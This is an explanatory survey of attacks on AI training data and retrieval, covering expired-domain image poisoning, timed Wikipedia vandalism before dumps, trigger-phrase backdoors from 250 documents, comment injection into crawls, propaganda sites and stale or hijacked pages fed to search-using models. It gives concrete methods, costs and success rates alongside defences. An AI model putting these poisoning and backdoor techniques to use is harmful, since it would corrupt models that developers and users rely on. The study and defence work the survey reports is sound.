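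The researchers chose ten labels from ImageNet. For each label, they found 1,000 images that were hosted on domains available to buy and had captions containing the label. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 images with one unrelated picture. Buying the domains for all ten labels would have cost at most $1,000. After training, the model gave the wrong label to six of the ten pictures.

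They also tried to fool the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The filter blocks a picture if its CLIP vector is too close to the vectors for a list of sexual or otherwise unsafe concepts. For each of ten harmless pictures, the researchers found 1,000 entries on buyable domains that LAION's own metadata labelled unsafe, and replaced the images with the harmless picture. The filter then blocked nine of the ten. (The main text says the success rate was "above 90%", but the appendix says 90%, which is the figure that fits ten pictures.)

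A thousand images are 0.00025% of LAION-400M. All twenty attacks took place in the same training run, which therefore included up to 20,000 replaced images, or about 0.005% of the data.

The attack probably works with such a small fraction of the dataset because its goal is very narrow. CLIP learns from batches of image-caption pairs, and each training step moves an image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. With 3,072 pairs per batch, a given target picture appears only about once in every 133 batches. But training goes through the whole dataset 32 times, so the picture appears some 32,000 times, each time with a caption containing the word "apple". The other 400 million images train the model on apples and on pictures in general, but none of them directly corrects this pairing. The attacker needs the model to learn only a single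 exception, which has almost no effect on its accuracy elsewhere.

Random errors do less harm than coordinated ones because they mostly cancel out. If a thousand random images have wrong captions, the captions are wrong in different ways. A small number of coordinated examples may also be enough to compromise a language model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents did so.

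The success rates are uncertain because the researchers tested only ten pictures per goal. If the pictures are treated as independent trials, six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The researchers also trained only one model, so the results may not carry over to larger models or to image generators. They selected labels with at least 1,000 suitable captions on cheap domains, and an attacker interested in a rare object might not find enough.

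The simulation also skipped some steps that could hinder an attacker. The researchers placed the pictures directly in their copy of the dataset, so all of them reached the model. A real trainer might remove duplicates first, leaving only one of the thousand copies. A trainer could also recompute how well each image matches its caption and drop poor matches, as LAION did when it built the list. A picture of something else captioned "apple" should score badly.

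The attack made the safety filter block harmless pictures, and someone could use this to suppress a particular image. Carlini and colleagues did not test whether the attack could make the filter let unsafe pictures through, which would be a more serious failure. A filter built on a CLIP model trained before the attack would not be affected.

### The search for real attacks

Anyone could have carried out this attack for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had. In Conceptual Captions, they checked the domains with more than ten images and found only the squatter.

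Of the 408 million images in LAION-400M, 175 million counted as modified by April 2022 and 183 million by August, when new downloads were compared with the original CLIP vectors from November 2021 at a similarity threshold of 0.99. Of the dataset's 5.6 million domains, 4.2 million hosted at least one modified image in the August download.

Most of the apparent drift, which affects nearly half of the images in nine months, is probably not real. The count rose by only 8 million between April and August. If 175 million images had really changed in the first five months, far more should have changed in the next four. More likely, the two teams downloaded or resized the images differently, which could push the similarity slightly below such a strict threshold.

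The researchers sampled a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains, which were too many to investigate one by one. The sample included the 700 domains with the most modified images. They found domains that still had their original owners, were up for sale or had redacted ownership records, but none that looked malicious.

This is useful evidence against a large attack, because someone who had replaced tens of thousands of images on a few big domains would probably have been among the 700. It is weaker evidence against a small attack, which needs only about a thousand images. An attacker could spread those over many minor domains, and the sample covered roughly one in a thousand of these domains. The search also ended in 2022, covered two datasets and would have missed an attacker whose server sent the original images to most visitors. No later search of this kind seems to have been published.

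The closest thing to a follow-up is *what-is-a-falcon-anyway* (lockfale, 2023), an online write-up from October 2023. About halfway through a list of 112,843 domains in Conceptual Captions, lockfale had found 4,829 expired ones, or between 8% and 9% of those checked. The year before, Carlini and colleagues had found only 1.04% of the dataset's images on expired domains, so expired domains probably tend to be small sites with few images each. The write-up explains how someone could get other pictures labelled as falcons, but reports no trained model and no count of people who downloaded a replaced image. It does not make clear whether lockfale bought any of the domains.

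The falcon in that title is the bird and has no connection with the Falcon language models or with RefinedWeb, the web dataset their developers built to train them. RefinedWeb appears in the table above because Carlini and colleagues added it to their measurements after it came out in 2023, but there seems to be no published account of anyone buying its expired domains to test an attack.

Catalogues of AI attacks describe this work differently. OffSecML, a wiki on attacks against machine learning, presents the falcon write-up as a use of the technique "for real", while PromptRiskDB's *Web-Scale Data Poisoning* labels the original study an exercise. "Exercise" is the more accurate description of both, because the known purchases of dataset domains for this purpose have so far come from researchers. Nobody has publicly identified a model that a criminal or a government poisoned this way.

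### The trade in expired domains

Criminals do buy many expired domains for other purposes. In the first half of 2026, people re-registered an average of 50,400 expired names a day under generic endings such as .com and .org, according to Infoblox, a network-security company. Including country endings, the total was about 65,000 a day, or roughly a fifth of all new registrations it observed. Many buyers are harmless, such as investors who hope to resell a name and security researchers who buy names to keep them away from criminals.

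The Hacker News' *Hackers Spend Nearly $7 Million on Expired Domains* (2026) quotes the auction site DropCatch.com as saying that 60,000 to 85,000 .com and .net names become available every day. That is more than the number of names re-registered daily under all generic top-level domains combined, so many lapsed names probably stay available for some time. A name nobody else wants costs little more than the registration fee.

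An expired domain that still gets visitors can cost much more. Infoblox's *7 million in expired domains fuel a streaming empire* describes a group it calls Sable Squirrel, which controls more than 10,000 domains and uses them for pirated football streams, gambling and malware. Some of the domains previously belonged to a French football club, a Brazilian community bank and a General Electric health campaign. Infoblox confirmed that the group had paid over $430,000 for about 160 expired domains, an average of around $2,700 each, and used this to estimate that it had spent more than $7 million in total. The estimate assumes that those 160 domains are typical, and it is too high if Infoblox could find prices more easily for expensive domains.

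Sable Squirrel pays for domains with inbound links, remaining visitors and a good reputation with security software. A dataset poisoner would instead want domains with many images listed in the dataset and suitable captions. A defunct photo blog could have thousands of images in LAION-400M and almost no visitors, which would make its domain worthless to a gambling operation and cheap for a poisoner. This may be why control of a dataset can cost $60 while gambling sites pay thousands of dollars for a single domain. High prices in the criminal market therefore do little to protect datasets.

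Infoblox's *Dropcatch Scavengers* (2026) describes other groups, which buy expired domains that earlier criminals had used and redirect the remaining traffic to scams and malware. These buyers, too, want people to visit the domains. None of the three Infoblox reports indicates that a buyer was interested in AI training data.

In *Echoes of the Past*, presented at a web-security workshop in February 2026, Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues monitored domain registrations for 32 days in July and August 2025 and found 1.5 million re-registered names, about 46,600 a day. Infoblox's business customers looked up 66,000 of them, and the researchers classified 9,171 of those, or 13.9%, as malicious. Gambling sites made up about four fifths of the malicious domains that Infoblox did not already know about.

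(The study puts re-registrations at about 1% of all new registrations, against Infoblox's 20%. The daily numbers are similar, so the disagreement is about the total. Muzammil and colleagues count 144.6 million new registrations in a month, which is more than ten times what Infoblox's figures imply, and probably includes routine updates to existing records.)

These malware classifications are of little use for judging whether datasets have been poisoned. Muzammil and colleagues trained their classifier to recognise sites that harm visitors, such as scams and unofficial casino apps. It would label a domain benign if the domain served wrong but harmless-looking pictures to dataset downloaders. The researchers also examined only domains that Infoblox's customers had looked up, which might not include a forgotten photo blog.

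Their data includes one case that could easily involve image lists. A domain belonging to a content delivery network, a service that stores files for many websites, expired in July 2025 and got a new owner. Websites kept requesting files from more than 15,000 of its subdomains, and the new owner redirected the requests to a site for downloading social media videos. Infoblox describes a similar case involving a marketing company's file server. The server's domain lapsed after the company was taken over, and major news sites left the dead addresses in their pages for years. In February 2026, a criminal group registered the domain and used it to send readers to malware.

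A news site whose code still points to an abandoned domain faces much the same risk as a dataset that lists one. A delivery network's domain would be unusually valuable to someone poisoning a dataset, since buying it could give them control of images from thousands of unrelated websites. It is unknown whether these two domains appear in LAION or DataComp. If they do, their current owners are more likely to cause missing files than poisoned ones, because a program downloading images will usually reject a web page.

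Infoblox also points out that some changes of ownership are hard to detect, which complicates any search for attacks. Its count includes only names that expired completely and then reappeared with a new creation date. A name transferred before deletion, for instance at a registrar's auction, usually keeps its old creation date, and privacy rules now hide most owners' names. Carlini and colleagues used the purchase date in the ownership record to identify new owners, so their search could have missed a buyer who acquired a name at such an auction if the record still showed the old date.

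Researchers could get a better answer by comparing a list of recently re-registered domains with the URLs in a large dataset, and then requesting the images. Infoblox has the registration data, and the datasets' URLs are public, but neither Infoblox nor Muzammil and colleagues report making this comparison.

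## Planting content before a crawl or snapshot

A snapshot prevents split-view poisoning, but it also keeps whatever was wrong with a page when it was copied. Instead of buying a listed domain, an attacker may only need to add text to a page shortly before someone else copies it, and many websites let strangers add text.

### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead offers dumps, which are snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Many language models have been trained on these dumps. According to Carlini and colleagues, English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an influential early language model. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, so frontrunning (making a malicious edit just before the snapshot) works only if the attacker can predict when the dump will reach a given article.

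When Carlini and colleagues studied the process in 2022, English Wikipedia's dumps started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, and each copied its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers. They worked at almost the same pace every time, and Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published the start time live. If the current dump starts at $t_0$ and the previous one started at $t_{0,\text{prev}}$, the copying time of article $i$ is roughly

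$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

An article that the program reached nine hours into the last dump will come up about nine hours into this one.

Wikimedia did not publish $t_{i,\text{prev}}$, but it can be estimated from the public edit history. The program must have copied an article after the last edit that appears in the dump and before the first edit that doesn't. Those two edits can be days apart, but because the program copied articles in order, edits to neighbouring articles narrow the interval. The average error in the researchers' estimates of past copying times was at most 27 minutes, and their predictions for the next dump were mostly within another 30 minutes.

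An edit can miss the dump in two ways. If the attacker makes it too late, the program has already copied the article, and if the attacker makes it too early, an editor reverts it first. The researchers therefore shifted every edit by an adjustment $a$ from the predicted time $\hat{t}_i$ and calculated the share of edits that would get in:

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} \bigl(1 - p_{rev}(\hat{t}_i + a;\, t_i^{\text{high}})\bigr) \cdot \bigl(1 - \mathbb{1}[\hat{t}_i + a > t_i^{\text{low}}]\bigr)$$

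Here $D$ is the set of articles, and $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$ are the earliest and latest times the program could have copied article $i$. The first bracket is the chance that no editor reverts the change before $t_i^{\text{high}}$. The second is zero if the edit comes after $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and one otherwise. The best choice of $a$ gives 6.5%.

The 6.5% figure that Carlini and colleagues give for Wikipedia is more useful as the chance that a single malicious edit ends up in a dump. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 altered articles in a dump would have to edit about 3,800. Carlini and colleagues describe the figure as the share of Wikipedia's documents that an attacker could poison, but that would require editing every article within about a day, and they acknowledge that rate limits and bans would prevent this.

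Some of the assumptions make the 6.5% estimate too low. The formula uses the least favourable copying time for each kind of failure, and it allows only one attempt per article, although an attacker could try again after a revert. Other assumptions make the estimate too high, because the formula ignores bans and the researchers picked the best $a$ with hindsight. They considered test edits unethical, so they measured the speed of reverts from real edits made between January 2021 and June 2022. About 32% of those reverts took more than an hour. The data leaves out false statements that nobody noticed, so a subtle edit would probably succeed more often than estimated.

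The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found success rates of 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of them, the attack was easier than in English. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between dumps, which makes the timing more predictable. These figures rest on the same assumptions and are rougher, because the researchers had to compile lists of words that signal a revert in languages whose Wikipedias they did not edit. The result still matters because multilingual datasets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, and the multilingual version of BERT was trained only on Wikipedia.

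### Random order or a day's wait

One remedy that Carlini and colleagues propose is to copy the articles in random order. The attacker then can't tell when an article's turn will come, and the edit has to survive until it does. Reverts on English Wikipedia take 2.5 hours on average (most are much faster, but the slow ones pull the average up). If the copying is spread evenly over 24 hours, the share of articles protected is

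$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 0.896$$

which the researchers give as 89.5%.

Random order would cut the attack's success rate from about 32% of articles to about 10%. The 32% is the share of reverts that take longer than an hour, which is roughly how accurately the attacker can time an edit. It is a fairer baseline than the 6.5% reported for the attack without any defence, because that figure is a deliberately cautious estimate. Random order would help less against someone who uses several accounts to restore the edit after each revert.

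The other remedy is to copy an article, wait, and apply any reverts that trusted editors make before releasing the dump. Editors undo about 50% of the vandalism they eventually catch within five minutes, and about 90% within a day. A one-day wait would leave a fifth as much of it in the dump as a five-minute wait. Changes from other accounts would be left out, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to remove good text. Neither remedy helps much with articles that few people watch, or with false statements that look right to a human reader.

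### How Wikimedia makes dumps now

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the problem before they published, and Wikimedia acknowledged it. In January 2026, apparently for other reasons, Wikimedia decided to publish text files from a new system alongside those from the old one and to produce both only once a month, according to its engineering log (Wikimedia, 2026). An attacker now gets one chance a month instead of two.

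The new system builds its files from a table of page histories in Wikimedia's internal data store, according to Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. Wikimedia updates this table every hour and checks it against the live data once a day. The timing formula only works if a program goes through article numbers at a steady pace, so it probably doesn't fit the new files. Frontrunning may not be harder, though, because an attacker would have only one time to predict if every article in an export came from the table as it stood at one known hour.

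Wikimedia now recommends the new files on its download page, but the old system still produces a file called pages-articles, and Wikimedia has no plan to remove it. That file has the current text of the articles, so it is a natural choice for training a language model. Wikimedia's notes on the change don't mention a random order or a waiting period for reverts, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 measurements since.

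### How many documents a backdoor needs

Carlini and colleagues point out that a general web crawl, unlike Wikipedia, has no editors to catch malicious changes and no trusted earlier version of a page to compare with. Legitimate pages also change so much between visits that a large change is not suspicious in itself. A model developer could trust only content that appears on many sites, but an attacker could then plant the same content on many sites. For now, the main obstacle is that most planted text never reaches the training data. Whether that is enough to stop an attack depends on how much planted text the attacker needs.

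Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appears but write normally otherwise. They also found that this number barely depends on the model's size. They trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a short passage of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text).

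The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as noticeable garbling. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Larger models train on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects seem to cancel out. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share when the researchers taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger.

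DFRLab overstates this result when it says that 250 documents can compromise the answers of very large and highly capable models. Gibberish after a trigger is a nuisance, and users who never type the trigger won't see it. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. They did not show that 250 web pages can make a model repeat a false claim or help with a dangerous request. They did train an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but they did this by poisoning its fine-tuning data, a smaller set of examples used in the last stage of training. This data often comes from contractors, and planting pages on the web wouldn't reach it.

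In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model in the study was small by current standards, so the number of documents needed may not stay constant for much larger models. The researchers put their documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them through a crawler and a series of filters.

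### Getting in through the comments

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often planted text would get through. They considered an attacker who owns no websites and posts comments on other people's. Their method, HalfLife, splits the inclusion probability into three steps:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

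| Step | How the researchers estimated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl | 3.4% |
| The comment is in the extracted text | They replaced real comments in archived pages with their own and ran a standard text extractor | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | They applied the public filters for Dolma 3, a large open training dataset | 5.5% |

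The last step combines simple rules about length and repetition (28.8% of the pages passed), a test for English (40.4% of the rest) and a quality score (47.1% of those). Multiplying the three steps gives

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. (The paper's introduction says 0.15%, without explaining the difference.) An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would therefore have to attempt about $250/0.0013$, or roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

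Most of those 190,000 attempts would be on pages without any comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments, since $250/(0.719 \times 0.055) \approx 6{,}300$. But many comment sections require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23%, had a form open to anyone. If only those pages count as injectable, an attacker choosing pages at random would have to try more than 800,000.

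The actual chance for a single comment is probably lower than these figures. The researchers didn't post on real websites but replaced comments that had already passed each site's spam filter and moderators, which a new comment might not. The pages had also already been crawled, whereas an attacker has to guess which pages the next crawl will include. Other developers may use stricter or looser filters than those used for Dolma 3.

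Dividing 250 by this probability also assumes that the comments would work as well as the poisoned documents in the backdoor experiment. The comments were fluent questions and answers of about 37 words, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments can create a backdoor, and a comment long enough to hold hundreds of random tokens might well fail the spam and quality filters.

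A short comment can get through because the filters score the whole page, and one false claim under a good article hardly changes that score. This may also explain one of Graf and colleagues' results. They had a language model reword planted comments over several rounds to improve their chances of getting through, but it made no significant difference. They suggest that developers could strip comments before training, or compare successive crawls and treat newly added user text with suspicion.

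Advertisements were not a workable way to plant text, although advertisers can place text on thousands of other people's pages. The researchers examined about a million ad slots in the same crawl. Almost 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text ad. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running the scripts that ad networks use to fill their slots. When the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually with a frame from another site, whose contents don't become part of the page's text. The little text that did appear was automatic topic suggestions or stray code, neither of which an advertiser controls.

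### What rewriting and further training remove

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase a few hundred poisoned pages of each kind. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of pages, so rewriting would remove nearly all of the poison in the 250-document experiment. When the planted text was a trigger followed by an unsafe answer, the answer survived in 70% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore defends fairly well against backdoors but poorly against false claims. This is expected, because a good paraphrase drops meaningless strings and keeps the meaning of everything else.

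To test whether such claims affect a model, the researchers trained small language models on data that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model preferred the favoured company in 20 new comparisons. Without the poisoned comments, the models preferred it a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poisoned comments added when they made up 0.1% of the training tokens. It gives results before and after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

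| Parameters | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the effect is about the same at every model size. After tuning, about 40% of it remains in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. With only 20 questions for each pair of companies, the last few points could be noise. The trend is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is far smaller than commercial ones, so it is unclear whether the effect would vanish in those.

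The study also used large doses. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest dose, 0.001%, was about 520,000 tokens. At around 50 tokens per comment, that is about 10,000 comments in the final dataset. If each attempt on a random page has a 0.13% chance of getting a comment into the dataset, an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages. The 0.001% dose added 11.2 points before tuning and 2.3 after. Shifting a model's opinion this way may take far more planted text than the gibberish backdoor does.

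### Mazes and poison already in the crawls

Some website owners already feed bad text to crawlers because they object to AI training. Crawler tarpits such as Nepenthes and Iocaine waste a crawler's time with an endless maze of generated pages. Site owners can also forward crawlers to Poison Fountain, a public service that returns text and code with deliberate mistakes. One code sample looks normal but does the opposite of what it should when a value is missing, and a sample sports report mentions a baseball team called the Fort Worth Astros.

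Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, looked for this material in Common Crawl. They checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had said were serving it, and downloaded the archived pages to make sure. In the six crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 different documents from three of the addresses:

- 495 from a Nepenthes maze
- 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit
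- 14 from Poison Fountain

The total excludes another 4,353 documents from two sites that belong to Iocaine's developer, because no Reddit post in the study had mentioned those sites. Even with these documents included, the total would be a tiny share of crawls that each hold about two billion pages. All three addresses belonged to the tools' own developers, and the one independent Poison Fountain site on the list did not appear in Common Crawl, so the count is weak evidence of how much ordinary website owners contribute.

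At least one page from the Nepenthes maze reached FineWeb, a large public training dataset filtered from Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues found it when they searched the parts of FineWeb that come from two 2025 crawls, which contain more than 443 million documents. The page includes the phrase "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. The researchers expected to find about one page, because the crawl it came from held 34 pages of the maze and about 3% of such pages passed when they ran FineWeb's filters themselves.

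The filters for code were much less effective. Three annotators checked 164 code samples from Poison Fountain and found errors in 66.5% of them, such as broken logic or misuse of a software library. Yet 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed the filters for StarCoder2, an open code model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Among the samples that passed, 65.2% had errors. The filters check whether a file looks like proper source code, not whether the code works, and 99.7% of Poison Fountain's code is syntactically valid.

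Text filters had a similar weakness. Poison Fountain's text mostly resembles technical documentation, and between 0.1% and 50.8% of it passed, depending on whose filters the researchers used. Genuine technical documentation passed at similar rates, from 0.2% to 55.3%. The strict filters were therefore removing text for its style, whether or not it was accurate. Language models were also unreliable substitutes for the human annotators. When six models applied the same definitions of an error, their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 among the annotators themselves.

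Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this, so its effect is unknown. StarCoder2's developers took their code from public repositories rather than web crawls, so Poison Fountain's code would reach a dataset like theirs only if someone uploaded it to such a repository.

### Propaganda in crawls

Propagandists can run their own websites, so they don't need to time an edit or get past a moderator. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin sites, more than 190 of them according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more for language models than for human readers. (Chatbots that search the web can also pick up false pages within a day, without any training.)

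DFRLab found about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 pages a year earlier. The site publishes a complete list of its pages for crawlers, which makes it easy to copy in bulk. These pages are very few among billions, but they could matter more on narrow subjects that few other sites cover.

It is harder to tell whether models have learned from such pages. DFRLab gave Meta's large open model Llama 3.1 405B the opening of an article and checked whether it could continue the text word for word. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the researchers used older propaganda. The model reproduced almost all of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times in 2023. It could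 not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

The RT result is good evidence that the article was in the training data, though it need not have come from Common Crawl, since other sites may have copied it. The failure with Reliable Russian News is weaker evidence of absence, because language models can reproduce only a small part of their training data. DFRLab also found that Common Crawl had saved pages from some pro-Chinese sites without any text, because those pages load the article by script. Common Crawl saves ad slots empty for the same reason.

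State media that nobody planted for crawlers may be a much larger source of training text than planted content. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports a search of CulturaX, an open dataset built from web crawls, using articles identified by Waight and colleagues. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, closely matched scripted newspaper articles or texts from a Communist Party study app, about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention the party's plenums (meetings of its central committee), the rate reached 24%. The test measures shared five-word phrases, so it also counts pages that quote state media at length to criticise it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues argue from six studies that government control of the media affects the models' output.

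Developers can block known propaganda sites, and *TildeOpen LLM* removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from its training data. But a blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives in *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), where trained annotators labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages. Many of those pages were on mainstream sites. Language models that read each page did better, but the best scored only 0.73, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Smaller models often flagged pages that merely discussed a narrative.

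## Retrieval systems that read outdated or hijacked pages

A system that searches the web can repeat planted text in an answer without waiting for a training run.

### From query to answer

When a user asks such a system a question, it turns the question into one or more search queries. The search engine looks up each query in an index it built earlier from copies of pages, ranks the matches, and returns their addresses with short extracts. The system may answer from those extracts or fetch some of the pages from the live web. The text it collects goes into the model's context, which is everything the model can read while it writes the answer.

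Some systems also summarise pages before the assistant reads them. In *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* ("The domain died, but the search engine remembers it"), Antipov (2026) describes this process in Anthropic's assistant Claude. One tool searches, another fetches the chosen page, and a language model summarises it before anything reaches the assistant. The user may never see the summary.

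As before, $x_i(t)$ is what address $i$ returns at time $t$. The search engine ranks the page by $x_i(t_{\text{index}})$, but a live fetch returns $x_i(t_{\text{fetch}})$. If the owner has corrected the page in between, a system that answers from the index will repeat the old error. If the domain has changed hands in between, a system that fetches the live page will get the new owner's text, even though the page was ranked on the old owner's text. Even if the two versions are identical, both may be wrong because the facts have changed and nobody has updated the page.

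### Genuine documents that no longer apply

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often an outdated document turns a model's correct answer into a wrong one. It used 317 questions whose official answer had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 about software and 70 about the policies of online platforms. A typical change in law is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision that judges no longer have to defer to federal agencies' reading of unclear laws.

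For each question, the researchers took the old and the current answer from dated official sources and wrote both in the same format. These "documents" are very short. In the plainest version, the model sees only a year and a recommendation. If $E$ is the set of questions that a model answers correctly without any document, its poisoning rate is

$$P = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{i \in E} \mathbb{1}[\text{answer to } i \text{ after reading the old document} \neq \text{current answer}]$$

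Unclear answers also count as failures.

The error rate depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. When Llama-3.1-8B read old medical advice without further instructions, it got 30% of these questions wrong, and Qwen2.5-7B got 37% wrong. When the prompt said to follow the document if it conflicted with the models' own knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Without that instruction, falsely labeling the old document the "most current" one raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61%, but Llama's rose only from 30% to 34%, which could be chance.

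The table below shows poisoning rates when the prompt had both the instruction and the false label. (GPT-5.5 seems to have had the same prompt, but its samples outside medicine are small.)

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
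| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

A model that follows the old document here is doing what the prompt told it to, so these figures partly measure how well models follow instructions. They are still relevant because companies that build retrieval systems often want answers to come from their documents and write prompts accordingly. The 30% and 37% figures better indicate what happens without such an instruction, but Ahmed and colleagues tested that case only on the two small models.

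A model's ability to answer correctly by itself gave little protection against outdated documents. GPT-5.5 answered between 92% and 100% of the questions correctly by itself, depending on the subject, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

Models without retrieval also struggle with recent changes. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 97% of questions about long-settled medical reversals but only 61% of those about recent ones. Giving six models the current document instead of the outdated one fixed 97% to 100% of their medical errors. The models followed current and outdated documents alike, so the quality of their answers depended on which document the search found.

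### Dates, warnings and re-ranking

Telling the models the current date did little to help. For 50 questions where the exact date the old advice stopped applying was known, each model saw the same old document twice, once with a current date before the change and once with a current date after it. The correct response was the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one. Qwen2.5-72B got both right for 6 of the 50 questions and Llama-3.1-70B for 7.

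When the prompt also stated when the advice had lapsed, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly on all 50. Llama-3.1-70B switched on 47 when the end date was in a sentence and on all 50 when it was in a small table. The two small models improved much less. The large models' scores are less impressive than they sound, because an end date reduces the task to little more than comparing two dates. The failure with dates alone is understandable, since plenty of ten-year-old advice is still valid and its date doesn't show whether it is.

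In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded when asked about their status, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current documents, so its labels were not very informative. Despite labelling the outdated documents correctly, it got 35 of 53 questions wrong when instructed to follow those documents in its answers.

Another approach is to filter out old documents before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues built an index with one current and two outdated documents per question. An ordinary search chose the document closest in meaning to the question. Their alternative took the top four candidates and gave each one a score:

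$$\text{score} = \frac{M + R}{2} + \frac{S}{10}$$

Here $M$ is the similarity in meaning between the document and the question, and $R$ is the document's year, scaled from 0 for the oldest in the index to 1 for the newest. $S$ is 1 if the document has explicit wording about one recommendation replacing another, and 0 otherwise.

With correct dates, the re-ranker reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in tests of two models on law and medicine. For Qwen2.5-7B on legal questions, the poisoning rate fell from 64% to 54%. In all four tests, more than half of the answers were still wrong. Without dates, the results ranged from a 4-point improvement to a slight worsening. With false dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document and did worse than ordinary search.

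The scaling may be one reason for the modest gains. If an index covers 40 years, a document five years newer gets only about 0.06 more, and a slightly closer match in wording can outweigh that. In an earlier, idealised test, a rule that preferred the newest document cut GPT-4o's errors from 16 of 66 to zero. Such a rule would be risky on the open web because anyone can put today's date on a page.

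### Abandoned sites that still rank

After a domain expires, a new owner can replace its pages, and the new pages may keep the old ones' place in search results. Unlike outdated official advice, their content may never have been correct.

AIR Security, a security company, checked how often AI agents' searches could lead to abandoned sites whose domains an attacker could buy, a problem it called "Web Hole". Lagonsin (2026), in *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites*, reports that the company's researchers ran about 2,000 searches of the kind an assistant might make and checked roughly 6,500 sites. They found 36 sites, about 0.6%, whose domains were unregistered and available to buy. Two of them, pyquestions.com and thestackoverflow.com, came up in searches about a Python error and a web-programming command. Programming questions are a good target for attackers because an agent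 that looks up an error may have permission to run commands on the user's computer.

This finding comes from a vendor and shows only that an attack is possible. Antipov notes that AIR gave no evidence of mass break-ins through such domains. The 36 results were harmless dead links when AIR found them, because an unregistered domain can't serve a page. The exposure may also be shorter than with a dataset, since a search engine can drop a dead address on its next visit, while a published list keeps it indefinitely. But criminals already buy expired domains for their links and visitors, and they would also get any remaining search ranking.

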